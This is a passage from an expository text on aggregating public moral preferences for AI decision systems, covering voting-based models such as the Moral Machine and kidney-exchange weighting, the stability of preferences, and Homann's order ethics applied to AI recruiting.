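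Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and many combinations cause no trouble. It therefore does not show, as people sometimes think, that a society cannot have coherent values or that voting is arbitrary. In the invented city of the previous section, the settings lie on a line from A, which protects passengers most, through B to C, which protects pedestrians most. A resident who likes C best will probably prefer B to A. If every resident likes a setting less the further it lies from her favourite, majority voting gives a coherent ranking, and the median resident's favourite wins. This guarantee disappears once the city must also weigh travel time or privacy, because the options no longer lie on one line.

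The theorem also applies only to rankings, which record that Ana prefers C to A but not by how much. If the researchers could measure strength of preference on a scale that means the same for everyone, they could add up the scores and obtain a coherent ranking every time. Most designers of value-measuring systems have taken this approach. Unlike the test of mutual advantage, it requires them to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

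Whether a voting rule satisfies Arrow's conditions does not determine whether it is fair. For example, a majority can vote coherently, year after year, to put all the risk on the same few people.

### Letting models of voters vote

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad, Rahwan and colleagues, 2017) proposes using models of voters to decide what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, when there is no time to poll people. The system used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.

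The researchers began by describing each outcome as a list of 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would die. From a visitor's choices the software then learned 23 weights, one for each number. The score of an outcome is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the visitor's weights. If *x* and *z* are two outcomes and *β<sub>i</sub>* stands for the weights of voter *i*, the probability that she prefers *x* is

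$$P(x \succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

The function Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, it gives 50%, and if *x* is one point ahead, it gives 84%.

The next step was to average the weights of all *N* voters:

$$\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

The researchers did this in advance because a car would not have time to consult a million models in an emergency. The car would score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest-scoring one, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what to do.

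Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after averaging. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings, will accept the option with the highest average score. Plurality voting meets these conditions, as does the Borda count, in which voters give options more points the higher they rank them. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the averaged model can produce only a limited pattern of rankings, without the problematic cycles. However, the rules agree about the averaged model of the voters, and averaging may already have changed the result.

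Suppose two voters each score outcome X one point above outcome Y, and a third scores Y three points above X. Under the formula, each of the first two would choose X 84% of the time, and the third would almost never choose it. X would therefore get 56% of the votes and win. However, the average difference in scores is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, so Y wins under the averaged model. This happens because the third voter's weights are larger. Since the software infers large weights from consistent answers, averaging gives extra influence to people who answer predictably, who are not necessarily the people with the most at stake.

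Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual voters' models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. Both calculations rely on models of the voters, and, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would actually have chosen in those dilemmas. The individual models must have been rough, because the software had to estimate 23 weights from an average of about 14 answers per voter. In a simulation with only ten weights, the method found the right winner 84% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92% of the time with 100. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out over a million people.

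Cancelling errors does not help people who are outvoted. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, raised concerns about the fairness of combining moral preferences in a diverse population. A small calculation shows one reason for concern. Suppose 70% of voters care only about one feature of a dilemma and 30% care only about another, so the averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the options differ at random and by similar amounts on both features, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the dilemmas that divide the two groups, slightly less than its share of the population. If the minority wants the exact opposite of what the majority wants, it never gets its way. A separate majority vote on every dilemma would be harsher than averaging, because the minority would lose whenever the two groups disagreed.

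These systems are no longer in use, but researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country in the Moral Machine as a single voter with 24 learned weights. In one version of its experiment, the software generates 10,000 random dilemmas and calculates what each country and each candidate policy would choose. It then produces a set of scores and a list of the policies each country approves. Approval is closer to the idea of a contract than a score is, because the parties to a contract need an arrangement they can all accept, even if it is nobody's favourite. However, the software calculates these approvals, and no country has consented to the policies.

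Treating countries as voters also changes how much each respondent's answers count. Awad and colleagues' study had between 101 and 448,125 respondents per country. Averaging over individuals would give the largest national sample more than 4,000 times the influence of the smallest, while giving each country one vote would give a respondent in the smallest sample more than 4,000 times the influence of one in the largest. The respondents' answers don't determine which method to use.

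### Food donations and kidneys

The Moral Machine presented emergencies that most visitors will never face. Other researchers applied similar methods to decisions that organisations make every day. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, can send each food donation to any of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the nonprofit on a system in which stakeholders' models vote on where each donation should go.

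Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, describe the voters as a few dozen people who represented donors or recipient organisations, delivered the food as volunteers, or worked for the nonprofit. They were much better informed than visitors to a website, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness.

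This is closer to what Rahwan wanted than a survey of strangers, because the voters are affected by the system and know something about the decision. Their confidence in the models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a participant can recognise her own views in her model and still object to how the models' votes are combined. The people who eat the food also have no vote, and are represented only to the extent that the organisations that feed them speak for them.

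The kidney study gave the public a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the swaps that give the most patients a kidney, and several solutions may be equally good. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public preferences to choose among them. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared eight simplified types of patient. The researchers gave each type a weight based on how often people would prefer it, and the algorithm broke ties in favour of the solution whose patients had the highest total weight.

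Public opinion could therefore never reduce the number of transplants, which is a considerable safeguard, but the weights are open to question. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this does not make her transplant nine times as valuable to society. The workers might almost all agree that she should come first, yet think the difference between the patients is very small. The weights also stay the same between rounds, so a patient of an unpopular type is at a disadvantage in every tie.

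Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not advocate using its weights in a real exchange. They say a real system should have input from representatives of all the stakeholders, including patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. These groups would then supply the weights, but the exchange would still need a way to decide what to do if surgeons and patients supplied different ones.

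### Asking the same question twice

All these systems assume that a person who answers a question today would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice.

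The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in a second. In the second, they measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a question. Stability was above 99% when nearly everyone agreed about which patient should get the kidney, but lower for the three questions that divided people. In one of these, participants chose between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. They chose the underweight patient 53% of the time, and stability was 86%. For the other two divisive questions, stability was 86% and 88%.

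A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure cannot fall below 50%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. Still, most people's answers were far from random. Individuals varied widely, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on average 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement between sessions comes from the method. Even for simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. The real participants'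 inconsistency accounts for roughly the nine points between 89% and 80%.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On the divisive questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their own weights put the two patients close together, which suggests that they found these decisions hard. This is a problem for the people who build the models, because close decisions best show how a person trades one consideration against another, but the answers to them are unreliable. A food donation model that predicts 90% of a person's choices may also be close to the limit, if she would repeat no more than about 90% of them herself.

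Whether instability matters depends on what the answers are for. Suppose 60% of a population really prefer one patient, and each person gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. A large survey would then show about 57% in favour. The majority would look smaller than it is but would still be a majority, so Noothigattu and colleagues are partly right that errors cancel out. However, this works only if people err independently. If a news story about a transplant shifts many people in the same direction on the day of the survey, a larger sample does not help. Errors also cancel out much less in a system that models a single doctor or a few dozen stakeholders.

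Boerstler and colleagues had small samples, mostly from the United States, and their participants had no personal stake in the decisions. Doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent. The researchers recommend against using studies that ask each question only once to set policy on grave matters. Even a survey that repeats its questions over two weeks would not show how long its results last. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* relies on a data set that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Awad and colleagues warned in their manuscript that preferences "may well change" after self-driving cars begin to make such decisions and people die as a result.

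Repeating a survey also doesn't correct for asking the wrong people. A government could ask the general public about welfare decisions ten times without learning what claimants want.

### Advising and deciding

Defenders of these methods answer most of the objections so far by saying that a vote can inform a decision without settling it. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word. They hoped the Moral Machine would encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations. Noothigattu and colleagues also expected designers to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time, so that voting would settle only what those principles left open.

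Measuring people's values can help an official predict which decisions she will have to explain. A German ethics commission, for example, ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues say that a government which gives children no special status must explain its reasons and should expect a strong backlash if a car sacrifices a child, though they do not say that the commission was wrong. An official can use this advice even if the sample is imperfect and the exact size of the preference is uncertain, but she would be unwise to use the same data to calculate how much one person's life is worth relative to another's.

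The reply also avoids the objection that a survey of attitudes cannot justify a rule, because it no longer claims that one can. But it gives up much of what made measurement attractive as a basis for a social contract. If an official is free to ignore a survey whenever she dislikes the result, the survey adds to her authority without limiting her power. She could reduce this danger by saying beforehand which results would change the policy and by publishing her reasons whenever she departs from the survey.

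The kidney study suggests a stricter division of labour. The algorithm must first find as many transplants as possible, and it uses the public's weights only to break ties. The vote settles those ties, and nobody can overrule it after seeing the result. This works because most people would accept that more transplants are better than fewer. With risk scores in court, however, the parties disagree about what the score should achieve. Somebody would have to set that aim before the public could vote on the rest, and most of the moral dispute is about the aim.

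## Order ethics: changing the rules of competition

Order ethicists look for a rule that people with different aims would each prefer to the present situation, rather than trying to settle disputes about those aims. Karl Homann, a philosopher and economist who taught in Munich, developed the approach within German business ethics in the early 1990s, and Lütge later wrote a textbook with him. In English, *Order Ethics* (Lütge, Armbrüster and Müller, 2016) presents it as a form of contractarianism that draws mainly on James Buchanan. "Order" refers to the framework of laws and institutions within which people compete.

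When a company pays bribes, an order ethicist asks what the managers would have lost by refusing, and how a different rule could change that. Most critics instead look for greedy managers and recommend ethics courses.

### Two firms and a fine

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and each can either take care over safety or cut corners to save money. The invented figures below are their yearly profits, with A's first.

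| | Firm B takes care | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B takes care, firm A earns 5 by cutting corners and only 3 by taking care. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by doing the same and nothing by taking care. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore end up with 1, although both could have earned 3 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Lütge and colleagues assume that most social problems have this form.

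Even a manager who cares deeply about safety faces the same figures. If only her firm takes care, it may go bankrupt and leave the market to its rival. Homann thinks nobody can reasonably ask this of her. Exchanging promises doesn't help, since each firm gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

Now suppose an inspector fines any firm that cuts corners. With a fine of *F*, cutting corners against a careful rival earns 5 − *F*, which is less than 3 only if *F* is above 2. Against a rival that also cuts corners it earns 1 − *F*, which is less than 0 if *F* is above 1. A fine above 2 meets both conditions. With a fine of 2.5, the table becomes:

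| | Firm B takes care | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Firm A cuts corners | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Taking care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms earn 3 and neither pays the fine. Each firm would therefore vote for the fine, although it applies to them too, and would pay up to 2 a year towards the inspector's salary. But if the inspector catches only one offence in four, the fine has to exceed 8 to have the same effect.

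A fine between 1 and 2 can leave a firm worse off than no fine. At 1.5, a firm earns 3.5 by cutting corners against a careful rival but loses 0.5 if both cut corners, so each firm wants to do the opposite of the other. If one cuts corners and the other takes care, the careful firm earns nothing, whereas it earned 1 without a fine.

Firms can sometimes cooperate without an inspector. If they compete year after year, each can threaten to cut corners permanently if the other ever does. With these figures, the threat works as long as there is always more than a 50% chance of another year's competition. Minnameier and Neuweg, two scholars of business education, defend Homann in *Wie man Wirtschaftsethik missverstehen kann* (2019) and accept that cooperation can be stable in such repeated games. But each firm must be able to see what the other did. Minnameier and Neuweg cite research in which people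 cooperated less in larger groups and when they could cheat anonymously, and argue that modern markets are both large and anonymous.

### Three reasons to start with rules

Lütge and colleagues give three arguments for placing ethics in rules, all taken from Buchanan and his co-author Geoffrey Brennan. The first is that only a change of rules changes the situation for all participants at once. If firm A alone improves its safety, it bears a cost that firm B avoids, whereas the fine changes both firms' calculations together.

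They also claim that only rules can carry sanctions, and that only sanctions change incentives in a lasting way. A moral appeal may persuade one manager, but her successor will face the same financial incentives. Finally, good rules let competition serve moral aims. Once firms can no longer save money by neglecting safety, they have to compete by making safe products cheaply, and their managers can pursue profit without harming anyone.

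The last claim explains why order ethicists want to keep some dilemmas. If "take care" in the first table meant "keep prices high" and "cut corners" meant "undercut the rival", the same figures would describe two firms failing to form a cartel. Customers benefit from this failure, and governments employ cartel authorities to prevent such agreements. Homann wants laws that remove the harmful dilemmas and preserve the useful ones. He even thinks that, under suitable laws, companies have a moral duty to maximise long-term profit, because doing so serves consumers best.

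A rule that the two firms agree on is therefore justified only if their customers also gain from it. Otherwise, a price-fixing agreement would be justified.

### Mutual advantage as the only test

Lütge and colleagues argue that in a society without shared values, rules can be judged only by mutual advantage, because every other test presupposes such values. They imagine a company owner who believes he has done his duty by making profits and paying taxes. A group of stakeholders thinks he should also pay for a local day-care centre, so that mothers can return to work. A utilitarian could try to calculate which outcome produces more welfare, but neither side has a reason to prefer utilitarianism to its own convictions. An order ethicist would look for an arrangement that both sides prefer. If the company is losing experienced staff because there is no day care, for instance, the owner might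 share the expense with the parents and still be better off.

Homann defines "advantage" as whatever a person regards as one, which may be money, leisure, a clean river or the welfare of other people. An individual act does not have to benefit the person who performs it. A taxpayer loses money each time she pays, but over the years she may gain more from living in a country where everyone pays.

Buchanan applied the same test to politics. He gave each person a veto over the basic rules and distinguished two levels of rules. Constitutional rules set how a society makes its other rules, for example by majority vote, and post-constitutional rules are the laws it then makes. A citizen can accept a law she voted against because she agreed to the procedure and expects to gain from it overall. Lütge and colleagues add that people agree more readily on abstract rules than on particular outcomes,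 since nobody knows in advance how a general rule will affect her in every case. A large company faces less of this uncertainty if it can pay economists to predict the effects.

The veto makes it hard to introduce new rules. Lütge and colleagues imagine a society with a minimal state where one person proposes a ban on trading organs and fails to convince the others. The trade stays legal, because the old rules continue without agreement on new ones. Lütge and colleagues reply that ideas for new rules can come from many sources, including philosophy and literature. This may produce more proposals, but it doesn't make any of them easier to pass.

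Lütge and colleagues also set a limit to the theory. If one side can gain only what the other loses, no rule benefits both, and people have to share or make sacrifices. They leave open whether calling for sacrifices works.

### Filling gaps in the rules

No legislator or lawyer can foresee everything. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify exactly what each party owes, or if it is difficult or expensive to check whether a party has kept it. An employment contract, for example, states the hours and the pay, but can hardly state how conscientiously the employee should work or how considerately her manager should treat her. Each party could exploit these gaps, so a cautious person might refuse to sign even though both sides would benefit.

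Trust makes such contracts possible, so a reputation for fairness is worth money. Suppose a supplier charges a trusted buyer 100 for a part and a buyer who is likely to exploit the contract's gaps 120. A trusted buyer who gains 15 by exploiting a gap once will pay 20 more on every later order. Lütge and colleagues therefore describe ethics as a factor of production, like labour and capital. They add that a measure must also benefit other people to count as ethical, so successful publicity is not enough.

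Laws have gaps for similar reasons. According to Minnameier and Neuweg, Homann gives three: legislators react late to new developments, inspectors never catch everyone, and politicians often lack the competence to design good rules. Company ethics has to fill these gaps while they last. Lütge and colleagues find the widest gaps in international trade, where no legislature can bind all competitors. They expect fierce competition to erode companies' moral standards there unless customers reward good conduct. They propose that companies form associations and bind one another to common standards, so that none can profit from the others' restraint.

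Reputational damage is a weaker sanction than a fine because it works only if someone notices the misconduct and can take their business elsewhere. It therefore protects customers and suppliers better than people who live downstream of a factory.

### Differences from Rawls and from hypernorms

Rawls uses the veil of ignorance to make his parties equal, which lets him say which principles they would choose. Buchanan wants to explain how self-interested people who know they are unequal could agree on laws and property rights, and he declines to name any principles they would choose. Minnameier and Neuweg consider Buchanan and Homann's approach more democratic because it starts from people's actual interests, not from what an idealised reasoner would want.

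In practice Homann is closer to Rawls than this suggests. He thinks people would accept a market economy only if social policy cushioned the losses it causes and its inequalities also benefited the disadvantaged. The second condition is Rawls's difference principle, which Rawls derives from a choice made under fair conditions. Homann instead relies on a prediction about what real people would accept, so he would have no independent ground for objecting if a desperate population accepted less.

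Integrative social contracts theory, a rival theory in business ethics by the American scholars Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, combines actual and hypothetical agreement. It starts from microsocial contracts, the norms that a company, an industry or a country actually follows. A hypothetical macrosocial contract leaves communities free to set such norms within moral limits. These limits come from hypernorms, some procedural or structural and others resembling natural rights. When the legitimate norms of two communities conflict, priority rules help to choose between them, for example by giving more weight to the norm of the wider community.

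Suppose suppliers in one country customarily give buyers expensive presents that people in another country consider bribes. Donaldson and Dunfee would check both norms against the hypernorms and then apply the priority rules. An order ethicist might notice that the suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each has to match the others' presents, and propose a limit on their value that would save all the suppliers money.

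Lütge and colleagues object that the substantive hypernorms, which resemble natural rights, do not depend on anyone's consent. Someone who rejects a hypernorm has no more reason to accept it than the company owner had to accept utilitarianism. But a hypernorm gives grounds to condemn forced labour outright, even in a community that tolerates it, while under mutual advantage the people who profit from it have to agree before it ends.

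### People with little to offer

In the two-firm example, each firm agrees to the fine because it wants the other to take care. A person whose cooperation is worth nothing to the others cannot give them this reason to agree, which is the usual objection to contractarianism. Minnameier and Neuweg concede a version of this objection. They see no reason why someone without highly developed moral thinking would want to end a dilemma that does not harm him personally, as when people conveniently dispose of waste at the expense of developing countries or later generations.

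A defender of order ethics can reply that advantage includes whatever people care about, so if enough voters care about later generations, a rule protecting those generations is to the voters' own advantage. But the protection then depends on how many people care and how strongly, which is an odd basis for a right. In some cases, people's uncertainty about their own future supports a firmer reply. Anyone may have a disabling accident, so even selfish people have reason to support care for the disabled. This reply does not cover people born poor in other countries a century from now, because no citizen of a rich country risks becoming one of them.

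Homann and his co-authors also mention a "toleration premium", a payment that gives people who might otherwise disrupt the social order a reason to tolerate it. The premium could help poor citizens who are able to cause trouble, but not later generations, who cannot threaten anybody.

### An unjust starting point

Suppose a factory owner saves 10 a year by dumping waste that does 30 worth of harm to the neighbours. A ban would produce a net gain of 20, but it fails the test of mutual advantage because the owner would lose 10. The ban passes if the neighbours pay him between 10 and 30 a year. The test then requires the victims to pay to end the harm because the dumping came first.

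In *オーダー・エシックスの理論的基礎とその企業倫理としての可能性*, a Japanese analysis of order ethics, Shibata (柴田) identifies the theory's ethical goal as Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A ban with payments and a ban without them are both optimal in this sense, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. Minnameier and Neuweg recognise the general problem, which is that there are as many optimal outcomes as starting distributions, and economists have no accepted way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. They report that Homann requires a society to justify the starting distribution explicitly. But if everyone has to accept the justification, the people who own the most can refuse it.

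A better reply is that the owner should judge a general rule rather than a single ban. If factories upstream dump waste that costs him 12 a year, a rule against all dumping leaves him 2 better off, so he has reason to agree without payment. This works when most people both cause the harm and suffer from it, but an owner at the top of the river still loses.

One could also have the parties compare a rule with anarchy. Under anarchy the neighbours might wreck the factory, so even the owner at the top of the river is better off with a legal order that bans dumping. But a very unequal order passes this test as easily as a fair one.

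### Who writes and enforces the rules

The example assumes an honest inspector and a fine of the right size. But real politicians compete too. Minnameier and Neuweg note that politicians have to win votes and keep companies from moving to countries with lower taxes, so they may be no freer to impose a good rule than firm A was to take care alone. Homann's student Ingo Pies therefore added a third level to the theory, where everyone affected discusses which rules a society needs before politicians change them.

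Companies often write rules themselves where governments are weak. Lütge and colleagues cite a study of the petroleum industry by Pies and others, in which oil companies moved from treating ethics as a cost to adopting voluntary environmental and social standards. The companies also supported a transparency initiative meant to improve government in developing countries. Lütge and colleagues concede that rules suggested by companies may weaken institutions, because governments may then put off necessary reforms, but they still consider such rules better than none when nobody can strengthen the law. It is hard to know when that is the case, because a company that prefers its own code to a law has an interest in claiming that the law is impossible.

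### Keeping the contract afterwards

A rule that everyone welcomed at the start may still fail later. In the University of Freiburg working paper *A Contractarian View on Homann's Ethical Approach*, Davies, Franke and colleagues (2022) argue that Homann largely neglects the constraints that apply once the contract exists. He requires rules to be incentive-compatible, meaning that people find it in their interest to follow them, but Davies and colleagues think he assumes this when he should show it.

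The first test of a rule is whether it is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misrepresenting facts that only they know. Suppose the regulator sets each firm's fine slightly above what the firm says it could gain by cutting corners. A firm that could really gain 4 reports a gain of 2, receives a fine of 2.5 and cuts corners anyway, for a net gain of 1.5. The rule looked sound when the parties agreed to it, but it relied on firms to report a figure they had reason to understate.

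The rule must also withstand renegotiation. If a fine would bankrupt a firm and put hundreds of people out of work, everyone may prefer to waive it after the offence, and managers who foresee this will ignore the threat. Davies and colleagues cite Germany's constitutional limit on public debt, which they think proved vulnerable to renegotiation during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

Their remedy extends the toleration premium into an unconditional basic income. It would equal the most that anyone could expect under anarchy, so that nobody would gain by letting the contract collapse. If three citizens could expect 1, 2 and 6 under anarchy, each would receive 6. This would cost 18, although paying them 1, 2 and 6, a total of 9, would be enough. Davies and colleagues accept this overpayment because people agree to the contract before they know which position they will have. They do not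 explain how a society would fund the income if its contract produced too small a surplus.

They also doubt that the prisoner's dilemma fits every moral problem. Sometimes one volunteer is enough, as when a single party has to bear the early costs of a reform that benefits everyone. They model this as a hawk-dove game, in which a player does best by yielding to an aggressive opponent and exploiting a peaceful one. The two firms play this game when the fine is 1.5. If people lose out when several of them act at once, a rule that names who must act can be better than one that makes everyone act.

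Davies and colleagues offer this mostly theoretical critique as an extension of Homann's work. They show that initial agreement does not guarantee compliance, but they do not show how often well-designed rules fail.

### Does the theory reduce morality to self-interest?

Scholars of business education in Germany and Austria have argued about whether Homann's theory is fit to teach. Georg Tafner criticised it in 2019, and Minnameier and Neuweg wrote their defence in reply. In a second article, *Die Angst des Königs vor dem Schachmatt* (2020), Tafner follows Michael Assländer and Hans Nutzinger in distinguishing two readings of incentive compatibility. On the moderate reading, rules should let people act morally without economic loss. On the radical reading, nobody may make a moral demand that conflicts with self-interest.

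Tafner finds the radical reading in Homann's own writings, for instance where Homann says that today people can be expected to follow moral norms only if they can hope to benefit. Tafner objects that a simplified model of selfish behaviour, meant to explain what people do in dilemmas, has turned into advice about how they should behave. He also points out that the same people who learn to pursue their own advantage at work are supposed to campaign in politics for rules that benefit everybody.

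Minnameier and Neuweg reply that the selfish agent is a tool for analysing dilemmas, not a description of human beings. They think most people are willing to act morally if others do the same, and that Homann relies on people's personal morality when they design, accept and follow rules. But they accept part of Tafner's last point and admit that markets alone do not produce citizens with the wider outlook that politics requires.

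Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "advantage". When Homann justifies a rule, he counts anything a person values as an advantage. When he predicts that both firms will cut corners, he has to assume that the profits in the table outweigh everything else their managers care about. If a manager would give up a profit of 1 to avoid feeling bad about exploiting a careful rival, a fine just above 1 is enough to make her take care. Davies and colleagues make a similar point with a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which a strong enough sense of fairness makes cooperation stable without any penalty. Personal morality can therefore partly replace a sanction, and a designer who ignores it may set penalties higher than necessary.

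This supports the moderate reading. A society can keep decent behavior from becoming a competitive disadvantage without teaching that decency must be profitable, and the two-firm example depends only on this claim. AI developers compete under similar pressure, and Häußermann and Lütge apply order ethics to them by adding a procedure in which stakeholders deliberate about the rules.

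## Deliberative order ethics: how stakeholders are to agree on rules

In *Community-in-the-loop*, Häußermann and Lütge (2021) want the stakeholders in one field of application, such as recruiting, to weigh the costs and benefits of an AI system together and agree on rules for acceptable trade-offs. They call this group an economic community. It is smaller than the whole society in Rahwan's "society-in-the-loop", the phrase their title adapts, and it includes the firms that sell and use the software.

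### Five complaints about AI ethics

Häußermann and Lütge begin with five shortcomings of AI ethics, drawn from existing criticism. The most important for their argument is that AI ethics neglects business. Firms build and buy AI systems to compete, so a manager who alone pays for fairer recruiting software is at a disadvantage, like a firm that takes care over safety when its rival does not.

They also think the field trusts technical fixes too much, since even a perfectly fair AI system may be ethically problematic. Suppose a program that analyses video interviews made errors equally often for every group of applicants. Some applicants would still object to having software judge their faces and voices, and correcting the error rates would not address that objection.

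Another complaint is that AI ethics focuses on individuals. Recruiting software can wrong a particular applicant, but the dispute over it is between groups that want different things from the labour market.

The remaining complaints are practical. Ethical principles are hard to implement, because an engineer told that hiring software should be fair still doesn't know which applicants it should pass on to the employer. It is also unclear how these principles relate to law, so a company that adopts an ethics code may not know whether the code interprets its legal duties or adds to them.

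A rule for a whole field would answer some of these complaints, because it would apply equally to competitors and give engineers more guidance than a principle does. It would do less to clarify the relation to law, since judges and legislators would have to decide what weight to give a private agreement.

### From a complaint to a rule

The procedure starts with a conflict. In a hypothetical case, several retail chains screen job applications with software bought from a few vendors. Parents who took years off to raise children notice that the chains reject them within minutes. The chains reply that the software favours applicants without career gaps because such people tend to stay longer.

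The next step is to identify the economic community, which consists of everyone with a stake in AI recruiting, including people who had no part in the dispute. Rejected applicants need to be included as a separate group because their interests differ from those of the applicants who get the jobs. The members then state what they value and what they lose because of the software.

| Party | What it values | Cost it reports |
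|---|---|---|
| Employers | Quick, cheap selection of good staff | Good candidates avoid firms that use the software |
| Vendors | Sales and trade secrets | Customers distrust careful and careless products alike |
| Successful applicants | A job that suits them | Hours spent guessing what the software rewards |
| Rejected applicants | A fair hearing | Silence, or a refusal without a reason |
| Civil society groups | Equal treatment | No access to figures on whom the software rejects |

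The members then deliberate. They question one another's claims, explain why a drawback matters to them and look for a rule that each of them prefers to the status quo. The rule should cover a whole class of uses, in this case all software that ranks or rejects job applicants.

Such a rule might forbid vendors from marking applicants down for career gaps and require a person to read every application that scores close to the cut-off. Employers would have to reply within two weeks and give the main reason for any rejection. An independent auditor would publish each product's rejection rates for different groups once a year. The parties could adopt the rule as soft law, which consists of standards, codes and agreements that guide conduct but are not legislation.

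Each party is supposed to consent because it gains. Suppose that, for every 1,000 applications, the rule adds €1,500 to a chain's costs, mostly to pay the people who read the close cases, but reduces what the chain loses from candidates' distrust of the software from €3,000 to €1,000. The chain then gains €500. If only this chain followed the rule, it would still pay the €1,500 but recover much less, because applicants cannot easily tell its software from its rivals'. It therefore has the same reason to want a common rule as the two firms had to want a fine.

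### Why the parties should deliberate

Häußermann and Lütge give two reasons for consulting stakeholders instead of having an expert calculate the best rule. First, there is no validated data on most of the harms and losses involved. A chain can estimate what it loses in candidates, but nobody has a tested measure of how much it harms a person to be turned away in minutes without a reason. Second, only the people affected can say which trade-offs are acceptable.

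The lack of data may be temporary. Dong and colleagues measured how many wrongful rejections people would accept to speed up welfare decisions, and researchers could do something similar for job applications. If missing data were the only problem, deliberation would be needed only until researchers had those measurements. The claim about who may judge a trade-off would hold even with better data, but a survey of applicants could satisfy it too. To justify deliberation, Häußermann and Lütge need to show that people can do something in discussion that they cannot do in a questionnaire.

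People in a discussion can change the options. Suppose the chains offer rejected applicants a second automated assessment, and the applicants answer that they would rather have a prompt reply with a reason, which the chains can provide for much less money. A survey that asked applicants to rate the second assessment would not have revealed this option. Deliberation lets the parties find gains that none of them knew about, which is probably the best argument for it within a theory of mutual advantage.

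Deliberation may also make concessions fairer. Spang argues in *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate!* that a fair compromise consists of fair concessions, and that people who want one should discuss their reasons instead of bargaining. In a bargain, the chains could withhold the prompt reply until the applicants dropped their demand for an audit. Both sides might still end up better off than before, and the result would then pass the test of mutual advantage. Spang would ask why the applicants should give up the audit, and an order ethicist has no standard besides mutual advantage for answering her.

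### Where the parts come from

The idea of an economic community comes from Donaldson and Dunfee's integrative social contracts theory, which leaves such communities free to set many of their own norms. Donaldson and Dunfee had in mind self-defined groups whose members share tasks, values or goals, such as a company or a profession. Häußermann and Lütge keep this freedom but count all stakeholders as members. In AI recruiting, the people with a stake in the software include a vendor's engineer and a rejected applicant, who share no task, and the applicant may not even know that software assessed her. Norms are unlikely to develop on their own in such a group, so it needs a procedure for making them.

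In *Creating Value by Sharing Values*, Schormair and Gilbert (2020) describe a five-step process in which a firm and its stakeholders justify their values to one another. The process may end in shared values, a compromise, an agreement to disagree, or open dissent. Schormair and Gilbert consider a trusted and independent facilitator a prerequisite.

Häußermann and Lütge's approach depends more on the stakeholders reaching agreement. A company and its critics can still deal with each other after agreeing to disagree, but if the recruiting community does the same, it has no rule, and the chains go on screening applicants as before.

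Schormair's (2017) dissertation, also called *Creating Value by Sharing Values*, includes an early two-step version of the model that shows the reasoning behind it. The parties first examine a proposal in four respects, each with its own test. They then connect the results without ignoring any of the four respects or treating one as absolute. The questions in the last column apply his tests to recruiting.

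| Respect | Test | Question about the screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Reciprocity and generality | Do the parties give everyone's values equal consideration, and does the discussion include everyone affected? |
| Political | Justifiable to every member of the political community | Does the software serve the general interest, for instance in parents returning to work? |
| Legal | Lawfulness | Does it comply with discrimination law? |
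| Ethical | Anchored in people's understanding of themselves | Can parents accept a program that treats raising children as a gap? |

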